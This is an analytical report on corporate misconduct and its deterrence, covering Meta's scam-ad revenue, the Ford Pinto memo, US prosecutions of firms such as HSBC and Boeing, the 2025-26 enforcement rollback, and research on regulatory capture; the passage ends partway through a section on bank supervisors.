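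PPC Land's *Meta charged suspected fraudsters premium rates while earning billions from scam ads* reports that Meta banned advertisers only when it was at least 95% certain they were committing fraud, and charged other suspected scammers higher prices. Like the fine at the Haifa day-care centres, the surcharge let them carry on if they were willing to pay, and the money went to Meta, which was supposed to stop them.

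According to another document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue. The company attributed 10% of its revenue to scams and banned goods, about 67 times that limit.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the documents presented "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He said the 10% estimate was rough and too broad because it included many legitimate advertisements, and that the 0.15% came from a revenue forecast and was not a fixed limit. According to Stone, Meta had reduced users' reports of scam advertisements by 58% worldwide over 18 months. If so, its efforts had some effect, though users do not notice or report every scam.

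The documents also contain evidence that deterrence worked. Meta's plan for reducing scams concentrated on places where regulators were about to act, which suggests that penalties mattered to the company. It seems to have treated a distant fine as affordable but a near and likely one as a reason to change. The plan therefore offered less protection to users in countries with less active regulators. The American paper mills similarly cut their pollution after a regulator fined one of their neighbours.

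A second set of documents concerned advertisements that Meta sold in China and showed to users in other countries. Meta reduced prohibited ads with a brief crackdown, but within a few months new Chinese agencies were flooding Facebook and Instagram with them. By mid-2025, prohibited ads again accounted for about 16% of Meta's revenue from China, Reuters reported.

### The Ford Pinto memo

Many people see a 1970s Ford memo as the classic proof that companies put a price on their customers' lives. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) said that Ford had delayed cheap improvements to the fuel system of the Pinto, a small car that could catch fire when hit from behind. Ford had supposedly waited eight years because its own cost-benefit analysis showed that the changes would be unprofitable.

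*Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage*, a Ford analysis that Mother Jones printed in 1977, compared the cost of a safer design with its benefits. Ford estimated that the design would prevent 180 deaths (valued at $200,000 each), 180 serious burns ($67,000 each) and the loss of 2,100 vehicles ($700 each), for a total benefit of $49.5 million. Changing 12.5 million vehicles at $11 each would cost about $137 million.

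The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected the popular account of the memo in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). According to WardsAuto's summary of his findings, the memo was about American vehicles in general rather than the Pinto, and it dealt with rollovers rather than rear-end collisions. Ford wrote it for federal regulators, and it did not discuss the cost of lawsuits. The memo's figure of 12.5 million vehicles supports Schwartz's first point, because it is about six times the number of Pintos that Mother Jones counted on the road.

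The memo therefore compared the public's losses with the cost of a proposed safety rule, as government agencies do when they write such rules. It did not weigh Ford's penalties against its profits. One can still object to Ford's method, because any value above about $690,000 per death would have made the safer design worthwhile.

Accounts differ on where Ford got its $200,000 value for a life. According to Schwartz, Ford put a value on life because regulators did. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015), the economist Kip Viscusi traces the amount to typical court awards to the families of people killed in accidents. He considers such awards far too low a measure because they mainly replace lost income rather than reflect how much people value staying alive.

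A less famous Ford document, quoted by the court in a lawsuit over a woman who burned to death in a Mustang II, is more damaging. It recommended that Ford "defer adoption" of safety measures until 1976 to save $20.9 million in design costs. Ford's staff were clearly weighing safety against profit, but the quoted passage doesn't include an expected penalty. In another case, an expert for the plaintiffs testified that Ford compared the cost of repairing defects with the cost of litigation. People believe the Pinto memo made this comparison, but the evidence here is the expert's description, not a company document.

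### Which documents become public

Because such documents become public mainly through lawsuits and leaks, they cannot show how often penalties fail. Suppose 100 companies consider breaking a rule, the threat of a penalty stops 90 of them, and victims sue three of the other ten. The public would see documents from only those three companies, all of which the penalty failed to deter, even though it deterred 90 of the 100.

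Readers also see only some of each company's documents. Bilott searched more than 690,000 DuPont documents, and as the victims' lawyer he was looking for damaging ones. People who leak documents also choose which ones to release, so Stone's complaint about a selective view is reasonable even if every Meta document is genuine.

Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because theory suggested that a rich, respected company with a reputation for long-term thinking was among the least likely to pollute on this scale. The case is therefore good evidence that all the usual restraints can fail together. Shapira and Zingales do not claim that DuPont was typical, and the case cannot show how often such failures happen.

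Companies also learn not to write such things down, which biases the evidence in the other direction. In the 1970s and 1980s, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors (GM) all produced detailed studies comparing the cost of safety features with the lives they would save, and these studies later turned up in court. In 1999, after a rear-end crash badly burned six people in a Chevrolet, a jury ordered GM to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate victims. According to a 1973 GM memo that the plaintiffs relied on, preventing all deaths from fuel fires would be worth only about $2.20 per new car to the company, while moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59.

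Viscusi tested how jurors respond to such studies in experiments with almost 700 people eligible for jury service. In one, participants read about a carmaker that had decided not to spend $40 million on a design change that would have saved ten lives. When the company had made no analysis, 85% of participants wanted to award punitive damages, and the median award was $1 million. When the company had valued each life at $800,000, the amount that courts had awarded the victims' families, the median rose to $3.5 million. When it had used the regulator's figure of $3 million, the median rose to $10 million. These results imply that a company that cares only about its legal costs should avoid studying the problem, or at least avoid leaving a record of the study.

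GM later discouraged its staff from using words such as "defect", "dangerous" and "safety" in reports. Viscusi suspects that GM did this because of the earlier verdicts, though he concedes that nobody has established the link. In 2007 GM estimated that it would cost $100 million to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch, which could cut the engine and disable the airbags. It did not report the defect until 2014, by which time it had linked 13 deaths to the switch. The regulator then fined it $35 million, the legal maximum.

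Even if GM had been certain of that fine, paying it would have cost only about a third as much as the recall, although lawsuits could have added far more. The company's own 315-page investigation mentions no study that weighed the risk of the switch against the cost of replacing it. Perhaps nobody made the comparison, or perhaps somebody did and avoided writing it down.

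## Prosecution records of large corporations

Companies that weigh penalties against profits, as Meta's staff did, have to guess how prosecutors would treat them if they were caught. In the United States, large companies often escape conviction even after admitting to crimes. But some of the largest have pleaded guilty and paid billions of dollars, which counts against critics' conclusion that such companies are too powerful to punish.

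### How a corporate case ends

An American company is criminally liable if an employee commits a crime at work at least partly for the company's benefit. Once investigators find evidence, the company usually hires a law firm to investigate internally, hands over documents and makes witnesses available. Its lawyers then argue for leniency. Few large companies risk a trial, so most cases end in one of four ways.

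| Outcome | Charges | Conviction | Judge's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty plea | Filed in court | Yes | Accepts or rejects the plea |
| Deferred prosecution agreement | Filed, then dropped if the company keeps its promises | No | Very limited |
| Non-prosecution agreement | None, if the company keeps its promises | No | None |
| Declination | None, though the company may have to give up its gains | No | None |

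Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, signed a non-prosecution agreement in June 2026. It admitted failing to stop about 80,000 illegal sales of drugs, chemicals and pill-making equipment to American buyers between 2016 and 2024, according to the IRS's *Alibaba Group and AUS Merchant Services agree to pay $600 million* (2026). Under the Justice Department's *Alibaba.com U.S. LLC et al. Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026), the company agreed to pay a $125 million penalty, forfeit another $200 million, improve its controls and report further violations by its users for three years. In return, the department promised not to prosecute it for the conduct it had admitted.

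The department alone decides whether Alibaba has broken its promises. If it has, prosecutors can extend the agreement by up to a year or bring charges, with Alibaba's own admissions as evidence. The agreement does not protect individual employees. The letter also gives the reasons for the deal. Alibaba had not reported the violations itself, and some of its controls had failed even after it tried to fix them. But it had cooperated and spent more on compliance, and it had no criminal record. Alibaba's payment processor, AUS, agreed to pay the remaining $275 million of the $600 million.

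A deal without a conviction can still be expensive. The $200 million Alibaba forfeited was the full value of certain illegal sales, although merchants made the sales and Alibaba earned only fees. If those fees were a tenth of the total, or $20 million, Alibaba paid about 16 times its gain, and a penalty that large would deter a company whose chance of being punished was above about 6%. But Alibaba's gain also includes whatever it saved over nine years by policing its merchants less strictly, and that figure isn't public.

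Under a deferred prosecution agreement, a judge has to approve the delay in bringing the case to trial. But in 2016 a federal appeals court held, in a case about the Dutch aerospace company Fokker, that a judge could not reject such an agreement for being too lenient. The law professor Kaleb Byars wants judges to have more power. He examined the 39 deferred prosecution agreements signed between 2021 and 2024, and in about two-thirds of them the penalty was below the range in the federal sentencing guidelines, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Kaleb Byars on the Case for Judicial Review of Deferred Prosecution Agreements*. Prosecutors openly offer discounts for cooperation, so a company may have earned its low penalty, but Byars objects that no court checks whether it did.

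Even a declination, the mildest outcome, can cost a company money. In June 2026 the German technology company Bosch became the first to avoid prosecution under a new Justice Department policy. It had cooperated and agreed to pay $36 million over exports to the sanctioned Chinese company Huawei (Jarvis (2026), in *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*).

### Arthur Andersen and the fear of convicting a large firm

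Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and the auditor of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. A firm with a felony conviction could not audit public companies, so Andersen gave up its licences. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, few of whom had worked on Enron. In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the trial judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

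Prosecutors' reluctance to convict large companies predates Andersen's collapse, the usual explanation for it. *Soft on Corporate Crime*, a 2019 report by the American consumer group Public Citizen, traces the policy to 1994, when Mary Jo White, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, gave Prudential Securities a deferred prosecution agreement, partly to protect thousands of innocent employees. In 1999 Eric Holder, then deputy attorney general, told prosecutors to consider such "collateral consequences" before charging any company. His successor, Larry Thompson, repeated the advice in a 2003 memo and mentioned deferred prosecution agreements as an option. Prosecutors signed fewer than five of these agreements a year before 2003 and more than 40 in 2007.

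Andersen was unusually vulnerable to prosecution. Auditors depend on their reputation for honesty, so clients began leaving before the trial started, and the conviction took away the licence that its whole business depended on. Most companies can survive a conviction more easily. PG&E, for example, kept supplying gas and electricity after its conviction. In 2013 the lawyer Gabriel Markoff looked for publicly traded companies that had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010, and found none. However, prosecutors may have convicted only the companies they expected to survive.

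### HSBC

The best-documented case of prosecutors holding back because of a company's importance involves HSBC, a bank based in London. The Justice Department's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering* reports that from 2006 to 2009 HSBC's American bank put Mexico in its lowest category of money-laundering risk and failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC Mexico. Traffickers, including the Sinaloa cartel, laundered at least $881 million through the American bank. HSBC also processed about $660 million in payments for customers in Iran, Sudan and other countries under American sanctions, often after deleting details that would have led other banks to block them. Staff attached warnings to some payments, such as "do not mention our name in NY".

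In December 2012 HSBC admitted all this and signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement. It forfeited $1.256 billion and paid $665 million in civil penalties, a total of about $1.92 billion. One analyst estimated that this was roughly five weeks of the bank's income. HSBC replaced almost all its senior managers and took back bonuses from its most senior compliance officers, but prosecutors charged none of its employees.

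The House Financial Services Committee Republican staff's *Too Big to Jail* (2016) uses internal US Treasury e-mails to reconstruct the decision on whether to prosecute HSBC. By early September 2012, the Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended that the bank plead guilty. The department revealed that it was considering a guilty plea on a conference call that included a British regulator, the Financial Services Authority. On 10 September George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, wrote to the chairman of the Federal Reserve. He warned that prosecuting such an important bank could spread financial trouble through Europe and Asia, and hinted that the Americans were treating British banks unfairly.

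The next day, officials discussed what would happen if HSBC pleaded guilty. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks in the US, would have to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking HSBC's American charter. The British regulators called HSBC the second most systemically important bank in the world and said that even the threat of losing the charter could cause a global financial disaster. The Justice Department's leaders said they wanted to understand the consequences better before taking "such a dramatic step". On 7 November Holder, by now attorney general, and his colleagues met HSBC's executives and offered them a deferred prosecution agreement instead.

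Officials described the offer as "take-it-or-leave-it", with a deadline one week later, but HSBC negotiated for another month. In the first draft, executives whose units failed a compliance review would lose their whole bonus for the year. In the final version, only senior executives could lose their bonus, and the loss was no longer automatic. HSBC also gained protection from prosecution for some transactions with sanctioned terrorists and weapons traffickers, provided it had already disclosed them.

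Besides the bank's size, federal officials' hurry to settle probably influenced the terms. New York State's financial regulator had settled with another British bank, Standard Chartered, that August, and federal officials did not want it to act first again. The Justice Department proposed $375 million for the sanctions violations before the Treasury's sanctions office had finished counting them. Officials at that office thought the figure might need to be higher but accepted it to meet Holder's deadline.

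According to American Banker's *Transcript*, Holder admitted in March 2013 that some institutions were hard to prosecute because of their size, after Senator Chuck Grassley had cited HSBC as a sign of a "too big to jail" mentality. Breslow (2013) reported in *Eric Holder Backtracks Remarks on Too Big to Jail* that he tried to take this back two months later, saying the department would prosecute any bank whose guilt it could prove. The committee staff concluded that he had misled Congress, because HSBC had already admitted its violations and lack of evidence was not the obstacle.

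The staff worked for Republicans investigating a Democratic administration, and the committee never formally adopted their report. The Justice Department refused to give them any records. The Treasury e-mails show who gave the warnings and when, but not how much weight Holder gave them. Still, the e-mails are more consistent with his testimony in March than with what he said in May, when he backed away from it.

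Nobody seems to have measured the danger of prosecuting HSBC. When the Justice Department asked the Treasury how much damage a prosecution might do, the Treasury said it could not offer a meaningful assessment. The most alarming warnings came from the government of Britain, HSBC's home country. The danger depended largely on whether another American agency would revoke HSBC's charter, and that agency could have said in advance that it would not. BNP Paribas pleaded guilty less than two years later and kept its American business. Regulators can raise the ceiling on a giant bank's fine by planning for the consequences, although Werle's model treats that ceiling as fixed.

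### Who gets agreements, and who offends again

Public Citizen argues that HSBC was typical of how the Justice Department treats large companies. Its evidence comes mainly from the Corporate Prosecution Registry, a Duke University and University of Virginia database that the law professor Brandon Garrett helped create. Between 2006 and 2018, 18% of the companies facing federal criminal enforcement received a deferred or non-prosecution agreement, up from about 2% in the previous decade. The share for individuals was 0.6% in 2018.

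Federal convictions of companies fell over the same period, from 296 in 2000 to 99 in 2018, according to the US Sentencing Commission. The agreements cannot account for most of that fall. Annual convictions dropped by almost 200, but prosecutors never signed many more than 40 agreements in a year, except in 2015, when 75 Swiss banks signed non-prosecution agreements under a special tax programme. Prosecutors must have brought fewer cases overall, either because they made less effort or because they found fewer crimes. Convictions fell under both Republican and Democratic administrations.

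Public Citizen found 38 companies that faced another federal criminal action after an agreement. Of these, 36 had appeared on the Forbes list of the world's 2,000 largest public companies, and half were banks or other financial firms. Twenty-four received another agreement. Public Citizen concludes that the agreements do not prevent companies from offending again.

That conclusion is too strong. The 38 companies account for 78 of the 535 agreements signed since 1992. The list would include any company with two successive agreements, so the other 457 agreements probably went to nearly as many companies. That means only about 8% of companies signed another agreement. Some of the later cases also concerned older crimes. HSBC signed its second agreement in January 2018 over currency trades its staff had made in 2010 and 2011, before it signed the first. However, prosecutors may have missed other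 crimes.

Public Citizen's evidence on broken agreements is stronger. Twelve of the 38 companies faced a new criminal action before an earlier agreement had expired, and another nine did within eighteen months after it ended. Prosecutors treated none of these as a breach. Across all 535 agreements, they penalised a company for breaking its promises only seven times, extending the agreement in four cases and prosecuting in three. The agreements rely on the threat of prosecution to make companies comply, but a company that knows this record has little reason to take the threat seriously.

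Individuals usually escape prosecution too. Garrett found that prosecutors had charged employees in only about a third of the cases in which companies signed agreements between 2001 and 2014. Werle recommends the reverse. The main defence of the agreements is that they protect innocent people. Under the Justice Department's manual, prosecutors should consider them where a conviction would do disproportionate harm to shareholders, pension holders and employees who did nothing wrong. Public Citizen replies that prosecutors give no such weight to the families of ordinary defendants. The defence has some force, because a large company has far more innocent dependants than one defendant has. But it justifies keeping a company in business, which a guilty plea with prearranged consequences can also do, and it gives no reason to spare the managers.

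It is still uncertain whether deferred prosecution agreements reform companies better than convictions do. *Corporate Criminal Prosecution and Corporate Misconduct*, a paper posted by Columbia Business School, found that companies with these agreements were less likely than companies that had pleaded guilty to be punished later for crimes or accounting misconduct, but more likely to break regulations. Among companies that had committed financial crimes, those that pleaded guilty had more weaknesses in their internal controls afterwards. Prosecutors do not choose between agreements and convictions at random, and they may offer agreements to companies that are already improving. Later punishments are also a flawed measure of misconduct when the same prosecutors decide whom to punish.

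The outcomes of the largest cases have changed since Public Citizen's report. *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026), by Gibson Dunn, a law firm that defends companies in such cases, counts six agreements between 2009 and 2020 with criminal penalties of $1 billion or more. In eight cases from 2022 to 2025, criminal penalties and forfeitures reached that level, and all eight involved guilty pleas. Gibson Dunn notes that the shift coincided with a September 2022 change in Justice Department policy, but it cannot establish the cause. Very large companies therefore cannot count on avoiding a conviction.

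### Boeing

In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, by concealing how a new flight-control system worked, but deferred the prosecution for three years. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion. Less than a tenth of this, $243.6 million, was a criminal penalty, while about $1.77 billion went to airlines and $500 million to the families of the dead. Prosecutors charged only one person, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

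In January 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year agreement with the Justice Department was due to end, a panel blew out of another 737 Max in flight. That May the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud. It was one of the few times prosecutors had acted on a breach. In July Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay a further $243.6 million and accept an outside monitor.

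Many of the families wanted a trial and thought the plea far too lenient. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected it in December 2024, partly because the court would have had too little say over the monitor and partly because the government would have considered diversity in choosing one. After further negotiations, a new administration gave Boeing a non-prosecution agreement worth about $1.1 billion in May 2025. Boeing would pay the same additional fine as under the plea, give the families another $444.5 million and spend $455 million on its own safety and compliance work. It would also choose an independent consultant instead of having a monitor.

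O'Connor dismissed the charge that November. He wrote that the agreement failed to secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe, but that he had no power to refuse the dismissal just because he disagreed with it. Prosecutors had found the company in breach of one agreement and then gave it another. The second was milder in one respect, because the department no longer had a charge pending against the company.

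Boeing is hard to replace because it is one of only two companies that make most of the world's large airliners and is a major supplier to the US military. A felony conviction could have complicated its military business. This may explain why both administrations wanted to settle, but not why one insisted on a guilty plea and the next dropped that demand.

### TD Bank and Wells Fargo

TD Bank's case resembled HSBC's but ended in a conviction. Between 2019 and 2023, three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through accounts at TD, the American arm of one of Canada's largest banks. In October 2024 TD pleaded guilty to charges including conspiracy to commit money laundering and agreed to pay about $3.1 billion, over $1 billion more than HSBC had paid for laundering on a similar scale and sanctions violations combined. TD was the largest bank in the United States ever to plead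 guilty to failing to maintain the required controls. It did not collapse, and its customers kept their accounts. TD matters less to world finance than HSBC does, so its case doesn't prove that a conviction would have been equally safe for HSBC, but it weakens the claim that convicting a large bank leads to disaster.

The Comptroller also barred TD's two American banks from growing beyond their combined assets of about $434 billion. The model for this was a restriction on Wells Fargo, whose employees had tried to meet sales targets by opening millions of accounts without customers' permission. The bank paid $185 million in fines over those accounts in 2016. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred it from growing beyond the roughly $1.95 trillion in assets it held at the end of 2017 until it improved its management and controls. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025.

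A company can pay a fine once and carry on as before, but an asset cap costs it more every year until it does what the regulator wants. If Wells Fargo would otherwise have grown by 5% a year and earned 1% on the extra assets, the cap would have cost it about $30 billion in profit over seven years, more than 160 times the 2016 fines. Nobody had to estimate the bank's gain from its misconduct or the probability of catching it, and the bank could not reduce the cost by delaying, the way it could with a fine.

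A cap on growth also avoids much of the problem that prosecutors feared with HSBC, since the bank stays open for its existing customers but cannot grow even harder to punish. It can hurt borrowers, because a bank that cannot grow may turn them away. Regulators can use a cap only where they control a company's permission to operate, and it would have little effect on a company with no plans to grow. Even this pressure worked slowly on Wells Fargo, which took more than seven years to satisfy the Federal Reserve.

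### The retreat of 2025 and 2026

Enforcement against companies changed abruptly when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Public Citizen has tracked the investigations and cases his administration inherited. By early March, officials had halted or moved to drop actions involving 89 corporations, according to Axios' *Dozens of companies get a pass from Trump administration, study finds* (2025). Public Citizen's *Canceled Corporate Enforcement* put the number at 166 after a year, and its *Trump Cancels Enforcement Against Corporate Criminal Defendants* put it at 205 by October 2026.

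| Date of count | Corporations whose cases officials had dropped or halted |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | 89 |
| January 2026 | 166 |
| October 2026 (cancelled cases only) | 205 |

Bloomberg Law's *White-Collar Enforcement Sinks Under Trump, Group Says* (2026) reported from the same research that at least 18 of the companies avoided $3.1 billion in penalties during the first year. Public Citizen's *Corporations Benefiting From Enforcement Rollback Funnelled $200M+ to Trump-Aligned SuperPAC* reported that companies whose cases officials had cancelled gave $210.5 million to a political fund aligned with Trump. The donations alone do not show that the money bought the leniency.

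The counts include open investigations, which do not establish that a company broke the law, and Axios points out that officials can restart paused cases. Many of the cases were civil. When the total stood at about 160, Public Citizen classed 64 as consumer protection, 22 as cryptocurrency and 15 as foreign bribery and corruption. Every new administration drops some of its predecessor's cases, and Public Citizen, a progressive group that opposes the administration's policy, offers no equivalent count for earlier changes of government.

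Criminal cases declined less sharply. Gibson Dunn counted 74 negotiated outcomes with companies in 2025, ranging from guilty pleas to declinations, compared with 104 in 2024 and 83 in 2023. The money recovered fell by almost half, from about $8.5 billion to $4.4 billion, but the share of cases ending in guilty pleas hardly changed. Gibson Dunn considers it too early to judge, since large investigations take years and always slow down when administrations change. The department also ended several outside monitorships early and now imposes new ones less often.

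The change is clearest in foreign bribery cases. In February 2025 Trump ordered a pause in enforcing the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the law against bribing foreign officials. Prosecutors resumed work under guidelines issued that June, which favour cases involving drug cartels, harm to identifiable American companies, key infrastructure or serious misconduct by particular people. Only two corporate bribery cases ended in 2025. In one, prosecutors declined to bring charges. In the other, a telephone company in Guatemala signed a deferred prosecution agreement over bribes paid partly with drug money. The law firm Gibson Dunn describes enforcement as shifting but not gone. Richard Nephew, a former State Department anti-corruption official, argues in *A Year Later* (2026) that the pause, staff cuts and reversed sanctions have weakened American efforts against corruption.

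### Size or a change of government

Both a company's size and a change of government can lead to leniency, but the evidence for each looks different. HSBC escaped conviction under an administration that was actively pursuing money laundering, and officials discussed the consequences for the financial system in their e-mails. The pause in bribery enforcement began with a presidential order and applied to a whole category of crime, regardless of a company's size or importance. Alibaba is one of China's largest companies, yet its agreement lists cooperation and a clean record as reasons for leniency and does not mention its economic importance.

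Boeing's case probably reflects both influences. To tell whether the cancellations of 2025 and 2026 favoured large companies, one would also need the share of cases against small companies that officials dropped. Public Citizen's *Tracker* covers more than 450 corporations, many of them well known, and is not designed for that comparison.

Large companies may nevertheless benefit more from political change because they can afford to wait for it. When the tracker listed just over 450 corporations, officials had dropped or halted cases against 166 of them, a little over a third. If a company under investigation expects the same odds after the next election and has the lawyers to keep its case open until then, its expected penalty falls by more than a third. A fine would then have to be about 1.6 times as large to deter it as well as before. A small company that has to settle within months would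 still expect the full penalty.

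## Evidence that firms influence or choose their regulators

The companies that escaped prosecution in 2025 because a new US administration lost interest in their cases were partly lucky. Companies can rely less on luck by influencing their regulators or finding more lenient ones. Influence can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. Companies can also engage in jurisdiction shopping, which means choosing where to incorporate, get a licence, fight a lawsuit or do business because the law or its enforcer there is lenient. Researchers have found good evidence of both practices but have less often tested whether large firms engage in them more than small ones.

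### What counts as capture

In the classic account of regulatory capture, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because a government can give them subsidies, fixed prices and protection from new competitors. The few firms that gain will work hard for these benefits, while the millions of voters who bear the costs hardly notice them.

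Suppose a rule raises prices by $1 a year for each of 100 million customers. A company with 40% of the industry gains $40 million a year and has good reason to spend $5 million lobbying for the rule. A company with 1% gains $1 million and would do better to let others pay. Stigler's logic therefore implies that large firms will try to influence regulators more than small firms do.

Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks, and lower where railways carried freight over short distances and so competed most directly with trucks. The pattern fits his theory, but it concerns how legislators write rules, not how officials enforce them, and it does not show what the railways did to get the limits they wanted.

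In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that scholars diagnose capture too easily, often just because an industry gained from a rule. They say a researcher should identify the policy that would have served the public, show that actual policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately caused the shift. An agency that was short of staff, or that a company persuaded with a good argument, would not count as captured. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still does some good but less than it should.

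### Officials with a future in industry

Many officials later work for the firms they used to regulate, which critics call the revolving door. The clearest evidence that this can lead to favours comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent. The office assigns applications more or less at random to examiners in a narrow technical field. Most inventors hire a law firm to handle the application, whose name appears on the cover sheet of every letter the examiner sends. Many examiners leave for these firms. After two years at the office they earn roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start at $160,000.

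Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to those examiners' later employers. The patent office granted 63% of the applications. Examiners who later left for a law firm were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more likely to grant a patent to the firm that hired them than to other firms. The lower figure comes from comparing the same examiner's decisions on different firms' applications, so it cannot be explained by generous examiners being more likely to leave.

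Tabakovic and Wollmann offer several pieces of evidence that patent examiners favoured their future employers because they wanted jobs, and not just because they respected those firms. Examiners also favoured other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, by about 5 points, as they might if they wanted a job in that area but did not know who would be hiring. Those who later joined a firm favoured firms near their old universities, while those who stayed at the patent office did not. The favouritism was strongest in years when law firms were hiring. The patents that examiners granted to their future employers later received 21% to 27% fewer citations, a sign that the examiners had let weaker inventions through.

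This evidence meets most of Carpenter and Moss's standard, but not the part about intent. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that they found no sign of explicit deals, and a law firm may benefit from an examiner's hopes of being hired without encouraging them. The study also does not show that large companies gain more. Lockheed Martin and General Electric use outside law firms for most of their patents, but a lone inventor who hired the same firm would get the same advantage. Finnegan Henderson recruited the most examiners, 48, but had the lowest grant rate of the 22 most frequent recruiters, at 54%. It may have handled harder cases, but favours from future recruits were evidently not the main influence on its grant rate.

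Lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, show nearly the opposite pattern. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them later joined private law firms. The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive.

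On average, SEC lawyers who left for private practice had been about as tough in enforcement as their colleagues. But those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC had been tougher while at the SEC. When a lawyer's future employer was at the 75th percentile for such work rather than the median, damages were 28% higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely and charges against the chief executive were 7.4% more likely. This is probably because these firms wanted people who knew how the SEC builds a case, and winning large cases was a good way to demonstrate that knowledge.

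The study also looked for favours where the temptation seemed greatest and found a few. Among lawyers who later joined specialist firms, those based in Washington were less likely to bring in criminal prosecutors. Companies also paid lower damages when their defence firms employed many former SEC lawyers. The prestige of the defence firm made no difference by itself, which counts mildly against the idea that rich defendants can get lighter penalties by hiring better lawyers. The study found no consistent difference in the pattern when the defendant belonged to the S&P 500, an index of the largest American companies.

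### Why both results can be true

The patent study tests whether officials favour a particular firm, while the SEC study tests whether officials with good job prospects are tougher in general. An official could be tougher in general and still favour one firm. Suppose an SEC lawyer handles ten investigations of equal size. She drops one to please a firm she hopes to join, and wins 28% more than usual in each of the other nine. The SEC still collects about 15% more than if a colleague had handled all ten normally, and its records of filed cases show only her toughness. deHaan and colleagues had no data on investigations that ended without charges, so they could not have detected the favour.

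The jobs also reward different behaviour. A patent examiner deals directly with possible employers, who want their applications granted, and her supervisor approves most of her decisions without much checking. An SEC lawyer's results are public, and she rarely goes on to work for a law firm she opposed in a case. None of the lawyers in the study did. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) similarly concludes that the revolving door can be desirable at one agency and undesirable at another.

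Industry ties may affect senior officials differently from ordinary staff. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on ordinary SEC staff inconclusive and turn to the agency's leaders. A division head who has spent years in the industry may share its view of what is reasonable without wanting anything from it. This would be hard to classify as capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, because nobody in the industry has to intend it. Banning officials from moving into industry would not prevent this shared outlook, and would probably make it harder for agencies to recruit good people.

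### Banks that lobby

Lobbying is a more deliberate form of influence. *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (Lambert, 2019) found that, around the 2008 financial crisis, regulators were 44.7% less likely to take severe enforcement action against American commercial and savings banks that lobbied. If regulators would act against ten of 100 banks when none lobbied, they would act against five or six if all 100 did. For the same deterrent effect on a lobbying bank, the penalty would have to be about 1.8 times as large (one divided by 0.553).

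Banks that expect trouble may be the most likely to hire lobbyists, so a simple comparison could make lobbying look harmful to them. Lambert tried to correct for this by using factors that influenced lobbying but should not have directly affected enforcement, and his estimate depends on that assumption. Each additional year of lobbying experience also seemed to reduce the probability of an enforcement action by 11.4%.

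Banks that lobbied had a 12% higher risk of default and almost 50% lower returns on their assets than other banks, according to *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, Lambert's Cato Institute summary of his own research. They also expanded more aggressively before the crisis and had more bad loans after it. Lambert thinks these results fit capture better than the other explanation for regulators' leniency towards lobbying banks, which is that a bank knows its own loans better than an outsider does and its lobbyists can persuade officials that it is sound. If that were the usual explanation, lobbying banks should have been safer than others. Lambert accepts, though, that some lobbying may have conveyed useful information.

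His study comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard, because the banks paid for influence, enforcement against them fell, and they were riskier. It is also the most worrying for deterrence, because a bank that expects leniency has less reason to be careful. Lobbying may therefore cause some of the violations that regulators then overlook. Large banks probably lobby more, since a lobbying office takes up a smaller share of their income. But the 44.7% is an average for banks that lobby, so it does not show whether a giant bank gets more from lobbying than a medium-sized one.

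### Two supervisors for the same bank

American banks can also choose among regulators, because they can get their charter, or licence to operate, from either a state or the federal government. This makes it hard to tell whether one regulator is more lenient than another or just has healthier banks. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, avoided this problem by using a rule from the 1990s. State and federal supervisors take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, with 12 or 18 months between inspections. The schedule does not depend on the bank's health, so any consistent difference between the ratings must come from the supervisors.

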